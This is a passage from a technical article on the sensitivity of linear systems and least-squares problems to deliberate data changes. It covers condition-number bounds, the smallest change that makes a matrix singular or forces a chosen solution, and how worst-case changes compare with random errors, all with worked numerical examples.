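which is never too small, to first order, and exceeds the worst case by at most a factor of √2. In the 3×2 example it allows the residual to change by 0.01% of its length, and the single altered entry does change it by that much. So the same attack moves the solution 100 times as far as the residual, in relative terms.

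### When κ² matters

Wedin's bound contains κ², but the term with κ² also contains ‖r‖/(‖A‖‖x‖), which may be tiny. To see when κ² matters, it helps to use two other quantities. One is the angle θ between b and the column space of A, which satisfies tan θ = ‖r‖/‖Ax‖. It is zero if the fit is perfect and close to 90° if the fit explains almost nothing. The other is a ratio that van der Sluis introduced,

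v = ‖Ax‖/(σₙ‖x‖),

which compares how much A stretches x with the least it could stretch any vector of that length. It is always between 1 and κ, and for a square system it equals the effective condition number.

Grcar proves that the condition number of x with respect to changes in A, measured in the spectral norm, lies between

κ√((v tan θ)² + 1) and κ(v tan θ + 1).

The upper limit comes from Björck's bound and the lower one from a 2003 paper by Alexander Malyshev. The two limits differ by at most a factor of √2, since a + 1 ≤ √2·√(a² + 1) for every a, with equality at a = 1.

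The gap between the limits comes from the weight matrix G = rpᵀ − qxᵀ. When the spectral norm measures E, the largest effect along w is the sum of the singular values of G, called the nuclear norm. The vectors r and q are always perpendicular, but p and x can meet at any angle. For w = vₙ, p points along vₙ. If x is perpendicular to vₙ, the attacker can use both parts of G in full, and the condition number equals the upper limit. This happened in the 3×2 example, where the attacker altered a second entry without increasing the norm of E. If x is parallel to vₙ, the attacker must divide a change of limited size between the two parts, and the condition number is close to the lower limit, provided σₙ is much smaller than the other singular values. Because of this dependence on the angle, Grcar thinks a closed formula is unlikely.

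For κ² to dominate, tan θ must not be small and v must be close to κ, which means that x lies mostly in directions that A stretches strongly. Three right-hand sides for the same 3×2 matrix show the difference. The worst change in x is for an attacker who can alter only A, again by a relative change of at most 10⁻⁶.

| b | x | v | tan θ | Grcar's limits | Worst change in x | Wedin's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
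| (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0) | 100 | 1 | 10,000 to 10,100 | 1.01% | 1.03% |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| (0, 1, 1) | (0, 100) | 1 | 1 | 141 to 200 | 0.014% | 0.03% |

The first and last problems have the same matrix, residual and θ, but their condition numbers differ by a factor of about 70, mostly because the condition number measures the change in x relative to ‖x‖. Altering the entry in the third row and second column moves x₂ by about 0.01 in both problems, but x is 100 times as long in the last one. If an attacker wants to shift x by a given distance, regardless of ‖x‖, the residual contributes a factor of 1/σₙ² whatever v is.

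In the early-clock regression, κ is 150, tan θ is 0.22 and v is only 3.2. Grcar's limits on the condition number are 184 and 256. Since x lies within about one degree of v₂, the actual value is about 186, near the lower limit. A change of 0.1% in A can therefore move x by about 19%, to first order, while Wedin's bound gives 48%. The square of κ, about 22,600, would greatly overstate the sensitivity of this problem.

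A large residual can also make a least-squares problem sensitive, even when A is well-conditioned. Grcar's *Optimal Sensitivity Analysis* shows that the problem is ill-conditioned with respect to changes in A exactly when A is ill-conditioned or ‖r‖ is much larger than σₙ‖x‖. Suppose an instrument reads 1, −2 and 1.01 at times −1, 0 and 1. The matrix has κ = 1.22, but the fitted line is almost zero, with x = (0.0033, 0.005), and the residual has length 2.45. The condition number of the problem with respect to changes in A is about 354. Small changes in the recorded times can therefore change the line's coefficients by a large fraction of their size, although not by much in absolute terms.

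Grcar's limits also show how far Wedin's bound can exceed the true worst case. Since κ is at least 1 and κ‖r‖/(‖A‖‖x‖) equals v tan θ, the bound is at most 2κ(v tan θ + 1)ε to first order. The true condition number is at least κ(v tan θ + 1)/√2. So for small changes, Wedin's bound is at most 2√2 (about 2.8) times the largest change in x that an attacker can cause by altering A alone. This holds whenever the least-squares problem has full column rank and a nonzero solution, and the attacker knows A and b and can change any entry of A.

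### Overestimates in standard references

Some other published bounds are much worse. Grcar finds a modest overestimate in Higham's form of the theorem, which replaces ‖b‖ by the larger ‖A‖‖x‖ + ‖r‖. A more serious one seems to have started in the 1983 edition of Golub and Van Loan's textbook. James Demmel's 1996 textbook repeats it, as does the 1992 documentation of LAPACK, a widely used software library for linear algebra. To first order, this bound on the relative change in x is

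(2κ/cos θ + κ² tan θ)ε.

The main fault is that κ replaces v. The lecture notes *Generalizing the Condition number to Full Rank Least Squares* derive the first-order change correctly and bound each term, but they introduce this fault at the end by using ‖Ax‖ ≤ ‖A‖‖x‖ to express the result in terms of θ. As in square systems, that inequality can be very loose, and the bound can then be too large by a factor of order κ.

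For b = (0, 1, 1) in the table, the LAPACK formula gives a bound of 1.03%, about 70 times the largest change an attacker can cause by altering both A and b. For the early-clock regression with a budget of 0.1%, the bound is more than 500%, although the true figure cannot exceed 26% to first order. These bounds are still valid, so relying on them won't lead anyone to underestimate an attack, but they are a poor guide to which data need protection. The formula gives the same result for b = (1, 0, 1) and b = (0, 1, 1) because both have the same κ and θ, although the first problem is far more vulnerable.

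### Bounds from the altered data

Wedin's bound is in terms of A, x and r, but the victim of an attack has only A + E, the changed solution x̂ and the changed residual r̂. Ipsen (2025), in *Solution of Least Squares Problems with Randomized Preconditioned Normal Equations*, gives a bound that is closer to what the victim needs. For changes in A alone,

‖x̂ − x‖/‖x̂‖ ≤ κε(1 + κ‖r̂‖/(‖A‖‖x̂‖)),

where ε = ‖E‖/‖A‖ and r̂ = b − (A + E)x̂. Both A and A + E must have full column rank and x̂ must not be zero, but κε need not be below 1.

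No such condition is necessary because the bound comes from an exact identity. The changed residual is perpendicular to the columns of A + E, so Aᵀr̂ = −Eᵀr̂. Multiplying b = r̂ + (A + E)x̂ by A† gives

x = −(AᵀA)⁻¹Eᵀr̂ + x̂ + A†Ex̂,

and therefore

x̂ − x = (AᵀA)⁻¹Eᵀr̂ − A†Ex̂.

This is the first-order formula with r̂ and x̂ in place of r and x, and it holds for changes of any size that preserve the rank. Ipsen leaves b unchanged, reasoning that changes in the matrix tend to matter much more. If b changes too, and r̂ is the residual of the changed problem, the identity has the additional term A†f.

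The factor ‖A‖ cancels when we multiply out Ipsen's bound, which leaves

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖E‖(‖x̂‖/σₙ + ‖r̂‖/σₙ²).

The victim can compute ‖x̂‖ and ‖r̂‖ but does not know ‖E‖ or σₙ, the smallest singular value of the original matrix. Suppose the victim is willing to assume that ‖E‖ ≤ δ. Then σₙ(A) is at least s = σₙ(A + E) − δ, which the victim can compute. If s is positive, the original matrix must have had full column rank, and

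‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ δ(‖x̂‖/s + ‖r̂‖/s²).

So the change must again be small, but this time the victim can check the condition. If the attacker may also have changed b by up to φ, the bound increases by φ/s.

In the 3×2 example, the victim of the single-entry attack sees x̂ = (1, 0.01) and a residual of length very close to 1. With δ = 10⁻⁶, s is 0.009999 and the bound is 0.0101. The true distance between x̂ and x is 0.01, so the victim gets a nearly tight bound without the original data. The bound covers every change within the budget, including an E that the attacker picked to make x̂ and r̂ look reassuring.

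The bound's weakness is that it depends on δ, and the victim can't tell from A + E and b how far the matrix has moved. The precision of the instruments usually suggests a reasonable value for accidental errors, but for a deliberate change the victim has to infer δ from what the attacker could have reached, and the result may be too large to be useful. In the early-clock regression, σₙ is about 0.128. If the altered matrix has a similar value, the bound gives no information once δ reaches 0.128, which is less than 1% of ‖A‖. An attacker can exceed that by shifting a single recorded time by 0.13.

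## The smallest change that breaks the problem or forces a chosen solution

The bounds so far limit the damage that a change of a given size can do. An attacker with a definite aim wants to know the smallest change that achieves it. The size of that change is known exactly when the aim is to make A rank deficient, so that the problem no longer has a unique solution, or to force the solution to equal a particular vector y.

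### The distance to a singular matrix

Suppose A has full column rank but A + E does not. Then (A + E)z = 0 for some unit vector z, which means Ez = −Az. Since A stretches every unit vector by at least σₙ,

‖E‖ ≥ ‖Ez‖ = ‖Az‖ ≥ σₙ.

The matrix E = −σₙuₙvₙᵀ has this norm, and A + E sends vₙ to zero. So the smallest change that makes A rank deficient has norm σₙ. Relative to ‖A‖, this is σₙ/σ₁ = 1/κ. The answer is the same in the Frobenius norm, because E has rank one.

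This result is usually named after Carl Eckart and Gale Young. Diniz (2017), in *Condition number and matrices*, proves it for square matrices in more general norms. Cucker, Hauser and Lotz (2009), in *Adversarial Smoothed Analysis*, credit James Demmel with noticing a wider pattern: most condition numbers equal, or nearly equal, the inverse of the relative distance from the data to the nearest problem whose condition number is infinite. Under a normwise measure, then, "ill-conditioned" and "nearly singular" mean the same thing. If we measure changes entry by entry, ill-conditioning and near-singularity are less closely linked for square systems, and Rump shows that the link fails for least squares.

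In Ipsen's system of two equations, changing one coefficient by 5% of ‖A‖ made the matrix singular. The smallest change that does this has size ‖A‖/κ, or 2.6% of ‖A‖, so an attacker who can alter all four coefficients needs a change only about half as large.

### When the bound becomes infinite

The bound κε/(1 − κε) for square systems becomes infinite when κε = 1, which is when the budget reaches σₙ. A better proof could not avoid this, because an attacker with that budget can move the solution as far as they like.

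If x has a component along vₙ, the attacker can use E = −τuₙvₙᵀ with τ slightly below σₙ. This lowers the smallest singular value to σₙ − τ and multiplies the component of x along vₙ by σₙ/(σₙ − τ), which is 100 when τ = 0.99σₙ.

If x is perpendicular to vₙ, there is no component to enlarge and that E has no effect. The attacker can then use E = −σₙuₙwᵀ, where w is a unit vector that makes a small angle α with vₙ and leans towards x. Solving for x̂ as before gives

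x̂ = x + ‖x‖ cot(α/2) vₙ,

which grows without limit as α shrinks. Take A = diag(1, 0.01) and b = (1, 0), so that x = (1, 0). With α = 0.02 radians, the second equation becomes approximately −0.0002x₁ + 0.000002x₂ = 0, and x₂ jumps from 0 to 100. The change to A is 1% of its norm.

Both changes also work for least squares. They leave the column space of A unchanged, so the fitted values and the residual stay the same while x moves far along vₙ.

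The attacker has to stop just short of making the matrix singular. A rank-deficient least-squares problem has infinitely many solutions, and many programs return the shortest one. If τ equals σₙ exactly, the shortest solution is x without its component along vₙ, which may be a modest change. The pseudoinverse, however, always jumps. Jia and Wan (2026), in *A Numerical Analysis of Sketched Linear Squares Problems and Stopping Criteria*, quote a lemma that if A + E has lost rank, its pseudoinverse differs from A† by at least 1/‖E‖ in norm, so the guaranteed jump is larger when E is smaller.

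### Two correlated columns

Suppose a regression has 10,000 rows and two columns, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between the columns is 0.99. The matrix AᵀA has 10,000 on the diagonal and 9,900 off it, so its eigenvalues are 100 and 19,900. The singular values of A are therefore 10 and about 141, and the condition number κ is about 14. By a common rule of thumb for regressions, a condition number around 10 suggests weak dependencies between columns and one above 100 suggests serious numerical trouble, so few people would be alarmed by a value of 14.

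Here v₂ = (1, −1)/√2, and the smallest change that makes the columns dependent replaces both values in each row with their average. This change has norm 10. Over 10,000 rows, the root-mean-square change is 10/√10,000 = 0.1 per row, or about 0.07 per entry, while each column has a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose a regression on the unaltered data returns the coefficients (1.2, 0.8). An attacker who moves the two values in each row 99% of the way to their average multiplies the difference between the coefficients by 100 without changing their sum. The difference goes from 0.4 to 40, so the regression now returns (21, −19).

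More data of the same kind would not help much. With a million rows, σ₂ would be 100 and the attacker would need a change with ten times the norm, but the shift per row would still be 0.1. Restricting the attacker to one column helps somewhat. The smallest change that makes the columns dependent is then to replace the second column with 0.99 times the first, which takes a shift of 0.14 per row. *Collinearity and Least Squares Regression* (Stewart, 1987) introduced "collinearity indices" for individual columns, which detect near-dependence and also appear in formulas for the effect of errors in the regression variables.

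### The largest condition number within a budget

An attacker who can't see the test data, as in Liu and colleagues' work, may want to make κ as large as possible. Suppose the budget is ‖E‖ ≤ δ in the spectral norm, with δ < σₙ. No such E can raise the largest singular value above σ₁ + δ or lower the smallest one below σₙ − δ, so the condition number of A + E is at most

(σ₁ + δ)/(σₙ − δ).

The change

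E = δ(u₁v₁ᵀ − uₙvₙᵀ)

attains this. It stretches A further in its strongest direction and shrinks it in its weakest, and its spectral norm is still δ because the two parts act on perpendicular directions. In the Frobenius norm it costs √2 times as much.

In the regression with correlated columns, a budget of 5 raises κ from 14 to 29, a budget of 9 raises it to 150, and a budget of 9.9 raises it to about 1,500. Nearly all of the increase comes from lowering σₙ. With a budget of 9, the attacker could still raise κ to 141 without changing σ₁. The part of E that raises σ₁ matters more if A is well-conditioned. For the line through three readings at times −1, 0 and 1, where κ is 1.22, a budget of 1 raises κ to 6.6, or to 4.2 if σ₁ is unchanged.

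A change to A can greatly increase κ and still barely move x. With A = diag(1, 0.01), b = (1, 0) and a budget of 0.009, the E above raises κ from 100 to 1,009 but moves x by only 0.9%, because x has no component along v₂. A different change of the same norm moves x by 206%. An attacker who knows b and wants to change x should therefore not use κ as the objective.

### The price of a chosen solution

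Now suppose the attacker wants the victim's solution to be a particular nonzero vector y. For a square system, E has to satisfy (A + E)y = b, or Ey = b − Ay. This requires ‖E‖ ≥ ‖b − Ay‖/‖y‖, and the rank-one matrix

E = (b − Ay)yᵀ/‖y‖²

has exactly this norm. The backward error of y, with b fixed, is therefore

‖b − Ay‖/‖y‖.

For an attacker, this is the price of y. The formula is exact for changes of any size, and it does not contain κ.

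For A = diag(1, 0.01) and b = (1, 0), the solution of Ax = b is (1, 0). Since ‖A‖ = 1, the perturbation sizes below are also relative to the norm of A.

| Target y | ‖b − Ay‖ | Price |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.01 | 0.0071 |
| (1, 10) | 0.1 | 0.00995 |
| (1, 1000) | 10 | 0.0100 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00005 | 1.0 |

To force (1, 1), the attacker puts −0.005 in the lower left corner of A and changes the 0.01 in the lower right corner to 0.005. The second equation becomes −0.005x₁ + 0.005x₂ = 0. This 0.7% change in A moves x by 100% of its length. Moving x the same distance to (2, 0) instead requires a change to A about 70 times as large.

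Forcing a very distant solution does not take a much larger change than forcing (1, 1). If y = tw for a unit vector w and a large number t, the size of the smallest change is close to ‖Aw‖, which lies between σₙ and σ₁. For w = vₙ it approaches σₙ, the distance to the nearest singular matrix. If only b can be changed, the required change is f = Ay − b, which keeps growing with t and for y = (1, 1000) is ten times as long as b.

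We can also ask which solutions an attacker can force with a given budget. *Towards a Backward Perturbation Analysis for Data Least Squares Problems*, by Chang, Golub and Paige, considers data where b is accurate and A is within a distance α of an unknown ideal matrix. It points out that a vector y is feasible given the accuracy of the data exactly when ‖b − Ay‖/‖y‖ ≤ α. If α is the attacker's budget, the vectors y that satisfy this inequality are the solutions the attacker can force. They fill an ellipsoid when the budget is below σₙ. In the example, a budget of 0.005 gives a thin ellipse that extends about 0.58 either way along x₂ and 0.005 either way along x₁. When the budget reaches σₙ, the region becomes infinitely long.

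A small backward error is normally desirable. Dereziński, Nakatsukasa and Rebrova (2026), in *Towards Universal Convergence of Backward Error in Linear System Solvers*, argue that backward error is the practically relevant measure of accuracy because the data are probably already somewhat distorted before they reach the algorithm. They prove that Richardson iteration, which repeatedly adds a multiple of the current residual to x, has a relative backward error of at most 1/k after k steps if A is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. The bound holds however large κ is.

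With A = diag(1, 0.01) again and b = (1, 0.01), the solution is (1, 1). One step of the iteration from zero gives (1, 0.01), which has a relative backward error of 0.99% but is wrong by 70% of the length of x. If A is only accurate to 1%, both solutions are consistent with the data, and it is reasonable to accept either. But somebody who gains from the second solution would need to change A by only 0.99% to replace the first with it.

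### Forcing a least-squares solution

In least squares, the attacker does not need the equations to hold exactly. The vector y is a least-squares solution of the changed problem if the new residual is perpendicular to the new columns:

(A + E)ᵀ(b − (A + E)y) = 0.

This is harder to analyse than the square case because E appears twice, which makes the condition quadratic instead of linear. Let ρ = b − Ay be the residual that y leaves in the original data. There are two simple ways to satisfy the condition:

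- Remove the residual altogether with E = ρyᵀ/‖y‖², as in a square system. This costs ‖ρ‖/‖y‖.
- Keep the direction of the residual and make the columns perpendicular to it, with E = −ρρᵀA/‖ρ‖². This costs ‖Aᵀρ‖/‖ρ‖.

The cheapest change is usually a mixture. Let the unit vector w be the direction of the residual after the attack. The attacker has to remove the part of A that lies along w, which costs ‖Aᵀw‖, and the part of ρ that is perpendicular to w, which costs the length of that part divided by ‖y‖. The two changes lie in perpendicular directions, so the squares of their Frobenius norms add up to

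‖Aᵀw‖² + (‖ρ‖² − (wᵀρ)²)/‖y‖².

The attacker is free to choose w. Minimizing over w is an eigenvalue problem, and for a matrix with more rows than columns the price of y is

√(‖ρ‖²/‖y‖² + λ),

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of AAᵀ − ρρᵀ/‖y‖². This eigenvalue is never positive when there are more rows than columns. If the attacker can also change b, with equal weight on the two changes, ‖y‖² becomes ‖y‖² + 1 in both places.

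The formula comes from Waldén, Karlson and Sun (1995), *Optimal backward perturbation bounds for the linear least squares problem*. Numerical analysts had known since the 1960s that one standard algorithm for least squares always gives a small backward error, but according to *Make the most of what you have*, for a long time nobody had a formula for the backward error of an arbitrary y. The 1995 paper gives a complete answer only in the Frobenius norm. In the spectral norm, it gives upper and lower bounds, and the exact answer under certain conditions.

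A nonzero residual can greatly reduce the change needed to force a chosen solution. The earlier 3×2 example with b = (1, 0, 1) has the same solution as the square system in the table, but its residual has length 1. Forcing the solution (1, 1) there takes a change of size 0.0001 instead of 0.0071. The attacker can do it by putting about 0.0001 in the third row and second column of the matrix. This is the κ² effect in Wedin's bound.

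Combining the two methods can also require a much smaller change than using either alone. In the early-clock regression, with readings of 1, 4 and 4 at times 10, 11 and 12, suppose the attacker wants to hide the upward trend by forcing the flat line y = (3, 0), which leaves the residual ρ = (−2, 1, 1). Removing this residual takes a change of size 0.82, and making the columns perpendicular to it takes one of size 1.22. The smallest change that combines them has size 0.122, or about 0.6% of ‖A‖.

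This is because ρ has a small component, of length about 0.16, along u₁. Making the columns of A perpendicular to that component would take a large change, because σ₁ is about 19, but removing it takes a change of only 0.16/3, or about 0.05. The rest of ρ would take a larger change to remove, but the columns of A are already nearly perpendicular to it.

Most of this change again falls in the column of ones, however. If the attacker can falsify only the times, the smallest change that gives a flat line is to report 11, 10.5 and 11.5. This change has size 1.22, ten times that of the unrestricted one. Restricting what the attacker can alter never reduces the size of the change needed, so if even the smallest unrestricted change that forces a harmful y is large, an attacker limited to smaller changes cannot force it. If that change is small, the data may be vulnerable, but the restrictions could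 still prevent the attack.

### Estimating the price for large problems

The eigenvalue problem involves an m × m matrix, and solving it directly takes on the order of m³ operations. For the regression with 10,000 rows, this is around 10¹² operations, far more than solving the regression itself takes. Researchers mostly want the backward error so that they can stop an iterative solver once it is small enough, and for that they need a faster method.

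The standard approximation is due to Rune Karlson and Bertil Waldén. For changes to A alone, it is

‖(AᵀA + (‖ρ‖²/‖y‖²)I)^(−1/2) Aᵀρ‖/‖y‖.

Computing the estimate requires only n × n matrices once AᵀA or a factorization of A is available. The true size of the smallest change is between 1 and √2 times the estimate. For the flat line, the estimate is 0.121 and the true size is 0.122.

The estimate also connects the price to the sensitivity matrix M. If y is close to x and d = y − x, the price is approximately

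√(dᵀM⁻¹d),

where the 1 in M drops out if only A can change. Small moves along vₙ are therefore the cheapest, since M is largest in that direction. Grcar used this relation in reverse, finding condition numbers from the backward errors of vectors close to x.

For large problems, *Fast randomized least-squares solvers can be just as accurate and stable* (Epperly, Meier and Nakatsukasa, 2024) replaces AᵀA in the estimate with (SA)ᵀ(SA), where S is a random matrix that compresses the m rows of A into far fewer while nearly preserving the length of every vector Az. After a set-up of roughly mn + n³ operations, each further y takes about mn operations.

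Widely used solvers rely on a simpler quantity, ‖Aᵀρ‖/‖ρ‖, from the second of the two simple attacks. Jia and Wan show that it is accurate when y is close enough to x and the residual is nonzero. But Hallman (2026), in *A Variational Equation and Lower Bound for the Linear Least-Squares Backward Error*, notes that this bound and two similar ones can all be too high at once, by a factor that depends on κ. In a test on a matrix with 8,899 rows and κ of about 3.5 × 10¹⁶, the first bound was several orders of magnitude above the true backward error. Daužickaitė and colleagues warn that it can also oscillate and then level off, so that a solver keeps running after its answer is good enough.

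For a solver, an overestimate wastes some computing time. For someone trying to protect data, it is worse, because it makes a harmful solution look more expensive to force than it is. They would prefer an estimate that is never too high. The Karlson–Waldén estimate has this property, but the randomized version can err in either direction. Hallman gives a lower bound that can use the same compressed matrix and still be reliable. With s = ρ/‖y‖, every unit vector p satisfies

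price of y ≥ 2|pᵀAᵀs|/(‖Ap + s‖ + ‖Ap − s‖),

and the best p gives equality. A poor choice of p makes the bound weaker but never wrong. For the flat line, p = v₂ already guarantees a price of at least 0.110.

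## Random errors compared with chosen ones

The results so far all concern the most harmful change of a given size. A random change of the same size usually does less harm, and how much less depends mainly on how many numbers in the data can change. If N numbers can change, the worst change can do up to about √N times as much harm as a typical random one.

### The average effect of a random change

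Let d be the vector of changes to the N entries, with Euclidean length δ. To first order, the solution moves by Jd, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of the solution with respect to those entries. Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the singular values of J. The worst change lies along the input direction that J stretches most, and it moves the solution by s₁δ.

A random change has a component along every one of J's perpendicular input directions. If these components are d₁, …, d_N, the squared movement of the solution is s₁²d₁² + s₂²d₂² + …. The squared components add up to δ², and a uniformly random direction favours none of them, so each averages δ²/N. The average squared movement is therefore (s₁² + s₂² + …)δ²/N, and its square root is

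‖J‖_F δ/√N.

*Average-Case Perturbations and Smooth Condition Numbers* proves this formula for a large class of problems. It builds on a 1986 paper on linear systems by Weiss and co-authors and on G. W. Stewart's 1990 work on random perturbations of matrices.

The damage from the worst change is √N · s₁/‖J‖_F times the root-mean-square damage from a random one. Since ‖J‖_F lies between s₁ and √k s₁, where k is the number of nonzero singular values of J, this ratio lies between √(N/k) and √N. It is close to √N when a single input direction causes nearly all the damage, and equals √(N/k) when k directions are equally damaging. The number k can't exceed the number of unknowns, which is often far smaller than N.

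Cheung and Zhou (2018), in *Stochastic Vs Worst-case Condition Numbers*, use the ordinary average instead of the root mean square, and their random changes can fall anywhere inside the budget. They prove that

1/(e√N) ≤ average effect/worst effect ≤ √(k/(N + 2)),

where e ≈ 2.718 and k is the smaller of the numbers of inputs and outputs. The left side is cautious. Their exact formula for problems with one output gives about 0.8/√N when N is large, and extra outputs can only add to the effect of a random change. So for large N the worst change does at most about 1.25√N times the average damage.

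### Square systems and the choice of norm

For a square system in which only A can change, N = n². A change of Frobenius norm δ moves x by at most ‖A⁻¹‖‖x‖δ, while a random one moves it by ‖A⁻¹‖_F‖x‖δ/n in the root-mean-square sense. The ratio is

n‖A⁻¹‖/‖A⁻¹‖_F.

The ratio of the damage from a chosen change to the damage from a typical random one is √n if all the singular values are equal, and close to n if σₙ is far smaller than the others. With 1,000 unknowns, a chosen change therefore does between about 32 and 1,000 times as much damage.

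An attacker who can change only b gains less over random error, because b has only n entries. The ratio is then between 1 and √n, which is about 32 for 1,000 unknowns. It equals 1 when all the singular values of A are equal, because every change to b of a given length then moves x by the same distance.

These figures change a lot if we compare changes of equal spectral norm. The worst change has rank one, so its spectral and Frobenius norms are the same. A random matrix spreads its effect over all n directions, and for large n its spectral norm is about 2/√n times its Frobenius norm. When the spectral norms are equal, a random change can therefore have a Frobenius norm about √n/2 times that of the worst change, and it does correspondingly more damage than it did when the Frobenius norms were equal. The ratio of worst-case to random damage drops to between about 2 and 2√n, which is 2 to 63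 for 1,000 unknowns.

The right way to compare random and chosen errors depends on what limits the size of the changes. Suppose every entry of a 1000×1000 matrix changes by 0.001, up or down. The Frobenius norm of the change is 1 for any choice of signs. The spectral norm is about 0.06 if the signs are random, but 1 if they follow a rank-one pattern (each row's signs either match the first row's or are all reversed). An attacker who wants each altered entry to look like an ordinary measurement error can use the rank-one pattern, so it is fairer here to compare errors with equal Frobenius norms. Comparing errors with equal spectral norms would allow the random ones to be about 16 times as large in each entry.

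Cheung and Zhou also consider budgets that limit the change in each entry to a fixed fraction of that entry's size. For a single output, the average effect is then at most half the worst-case effect, and it can still be smaller than the worst case by a factor of order √N.

### Two regressions

In least squares, the sensitivity matrix M equals JJᵀ, so its trace is ‖J‖_F² and the root-mean-square amplification is √(trace(M)/N), where N is the number of entries in A. In the 3×2 example with b = (1, 0, 1), the worst change to A moves x by 10,000 times its own size. A has six entries, so the root-mean-square amplification is about 10,000/√6, or 4,080. Because A has so few entries, an accidental change of size 10⁻⁶ still moves x by about 0.4%, compared with 1% for the worst deliberate change of that size.

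The regression with 10,000 rows and two correlated columns has singular values of about 141 and 10, and its coefficients are (1.2, 0.8). Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 1, so that ‖r‖ = 100.

| Problem | Entries that can change | Worst amplification | Random amplification | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×2 example, A only | 6 | 10,000 | 4,080 | 2.4 |
| 3×2 example, A and b | 9 | 10,000 | 3,330 | 3.0 |
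| 10,000-row regression, A only | 20,000 | 1.01 | 0.0071 | 141 |

In the large regression, where the columns have a standard deviation of 1, a change of Frobenius norm 1 alters each entry of the data by about 0.007 on average. A random change of this size moves the coefficients by about 0.007, while a well-chosen one moves them by about 1, which is enough to turn (1.2, 0.8) into (1.9, 0.1).

Collecting more data widens the gap. With a million rows and the same average change per entry, the random errors move the coefficients by 0.0007 because they cancel more thoroughly, while the worst change still moves them by about 1.

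The comparison is first-order, so it omits a systematic effect of larger random errors. Independent errors in the columns make them longer and less alike, which increases σ₂² and shrinks the component of x along v₂. Statisticians call this attenuation, and adding rows does not remove it. In the large regression, random errors of total norm 10 shrink that component by about a third, so the difference between the two coefficients falls from 0.4 to about 0.27. A chosen change of the same norm can make the columns exactly dependent.

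A nonlinear least-squares problem shows a similar gap between random and chosen errors. *Characterization of the Basin of Convexity for Multi-Snapshot Spike Deconvolution* estimates the positions of a few pulses from repeated noisy recordings, called snapshots. This matters for security because someone can inject false pulses to mislead a localization system. The paper constructs harmful noise by computing the derivative of the estimated positions with respect to the noise and taking the direction in which that derivative is largest. It compares this noise with random noise of the same Frobenius norm.

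The chosen noise produced clearly larger errors than random noise at signal-to-noise ratios above about 5 decibels, where the signal had more than about three times the energy of the noise. Below about 0 decibels, the chosen noise made the estimator fail, and the theory no longer applied. The paper's default settings have three positions to estimate and 1,020 complex noise values, or 2,040 real ones. For small noise, the worst-case error is then 26 to 45 times the typical random error, according to the √N comparison.

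With a fixed noise level in each of L snapshots, the paper's error bound for random noise falls in proportion to 1/√L, but its bound for chosen noise does not fall as L grows. Extra rows likewise gave no protection in the regression.

### Counting the gap in bits

Cheung and Zhou think the gap is normally very small in practice. They count the bits of precision that a calculation loses, which turns the ratio into a difference of logarithms. By this measure, the worst case loses at most ½log₂N + 1.44 bits more than the typical one, and ½log₂N reaches 20 only when N is about 10¹².

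This view is reasonable for rounding errors. Double-precision arithmetic keeps 53 bits, and in a system with 1,000 unknowns, where N is a million, the gap is about 10 bits, or three decimal digits. A user who expected 12 correct digits and got 9 would seldom notice.

But an attacker's changes are usually much larger than rounding errors. Someone who alters the data by 0.1% leaves only about 10 bits intact, so losing 10 more leaves almost none. A factor of 1,000 that would only reduce 12 correct digits to 9 is enough to raise an error of 0.1% in x to 100%. In the large regression, the gap between random and chosen errors is only 7 bits, but that is enough to turn a change nobody would notice into one that nearly removes a variable from the model.

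### Partial knowledge

An attacker rarely knows the worst direction exactly, but may know it partially. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the attacker's change and the worst change of the same Frobenius norm δ. This is the correlation between their entries, computed without subtracting the means. The attacker's change has a component cδ along the worst direction, so it moves the solution by at least |c| times the worst-case distance. If the solution is much less sensitive to changes in other directions, the movement is close to this lower bound.

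An example is the earlier factor cos θ cos ψ, for an attack on a square system that uses rough guesses of uₙ and x. The factor is a product of two cosines because it is the correlation between two rank-one changes.

A random direction has an average squared cosine of 1/N with any fixed direction, as Cheung and Zhou also show. A random error therefore typically has a |c| of about 1/√N. This is 0.41 in the 3×2 example, so an attacker needs fairly good information to do better than a random error. In the large regression it is 0.007.

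The worst change to the large regression is mostly a multiple of rv₂ᵀ. It raises the first column and lowers the second in rows with a positive residual, and does the reverse in rows with a negative residual, in proportion to the size of the residual. An attacker who knows only the sign of each residual can instead change every row by the same amount, using the sign to choose the direction. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, this achieves a fraction c ≈ 0.8 of the worst-case effect.

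Suppose the attacker guesses the signs and is right in 55% of the rows, with the same accuracy for large and small residuals. Then c falls to about 0.08. This attack is much weaker than the worst case, but it moves the coefficients 11 times as far as a typical random change. The chance that a random change would move them as far is below 10⁻²⁷.

When many entries can change, the average for random errors can therefore greatly understate what even a poorly informed attacker will do.

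### Ignoring rare directions

Lotz and Noferini define weak condition numbers, which leave out very harmful changes to the data when a random change has almost no chance of being one of them. They wanted to explain why computers accurately solve some problems for which the usual condition number is infinite.

Lotz and Noferini's main example is an eigenvalue problem for a pair of matrices A₀ and A₁, where an eigenvalue is a number z at which the rank of A₀ − zA₁ drops. For some square pairs, the determinant of A₀ − zA₁ is zero for every z, and the eigenvalues then depend discontinuously on the data. They give a 4×4 pair of this kind whose only eigenvalue is 1, and a formula for arbitrarily small changes that put the eigenvalues anywhere. The standard solver still returned the eigenvalue 1 correct to 16 digits, along with three meaningless values.

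Averaging over random changes does not explain this success, because the average amplification is also infinite for real matrices of this kind. Lotz and Noferini therefore choose a small probability p and define the weak worst-case condition number as the level that the amplification stays below with probability at least 1 − p. A second version averages the amplification over only the changes that keep it below that level.

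For the 4×4 pair, a base value plays the role of the usual condition number. When t is large, the probability that the amplification exceeds t times this base value is about 0.09/t. This probability falls too slowly for the average amplification to be finite, but the amplification stays below about 90 times the base value for all but one in a thousand random changes.

The same step lowers the largest amplification for ordinary least squares. In the large regression, ignoring one random change in a million reduces it from 1.01 to 0.035, a factor of 29.

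Lotz and Noferini call the discarded changes "numerically invisible". They add that they are not modelling how errors are distributed, and that accumulated rounding errors would need "a very good reason" to produce a badly changed problem. An attacker has such a reason, and the discarded set contains the changes an attacker would look for. The set's small probability under random sampling does not measure how likely someone is to choose from it.

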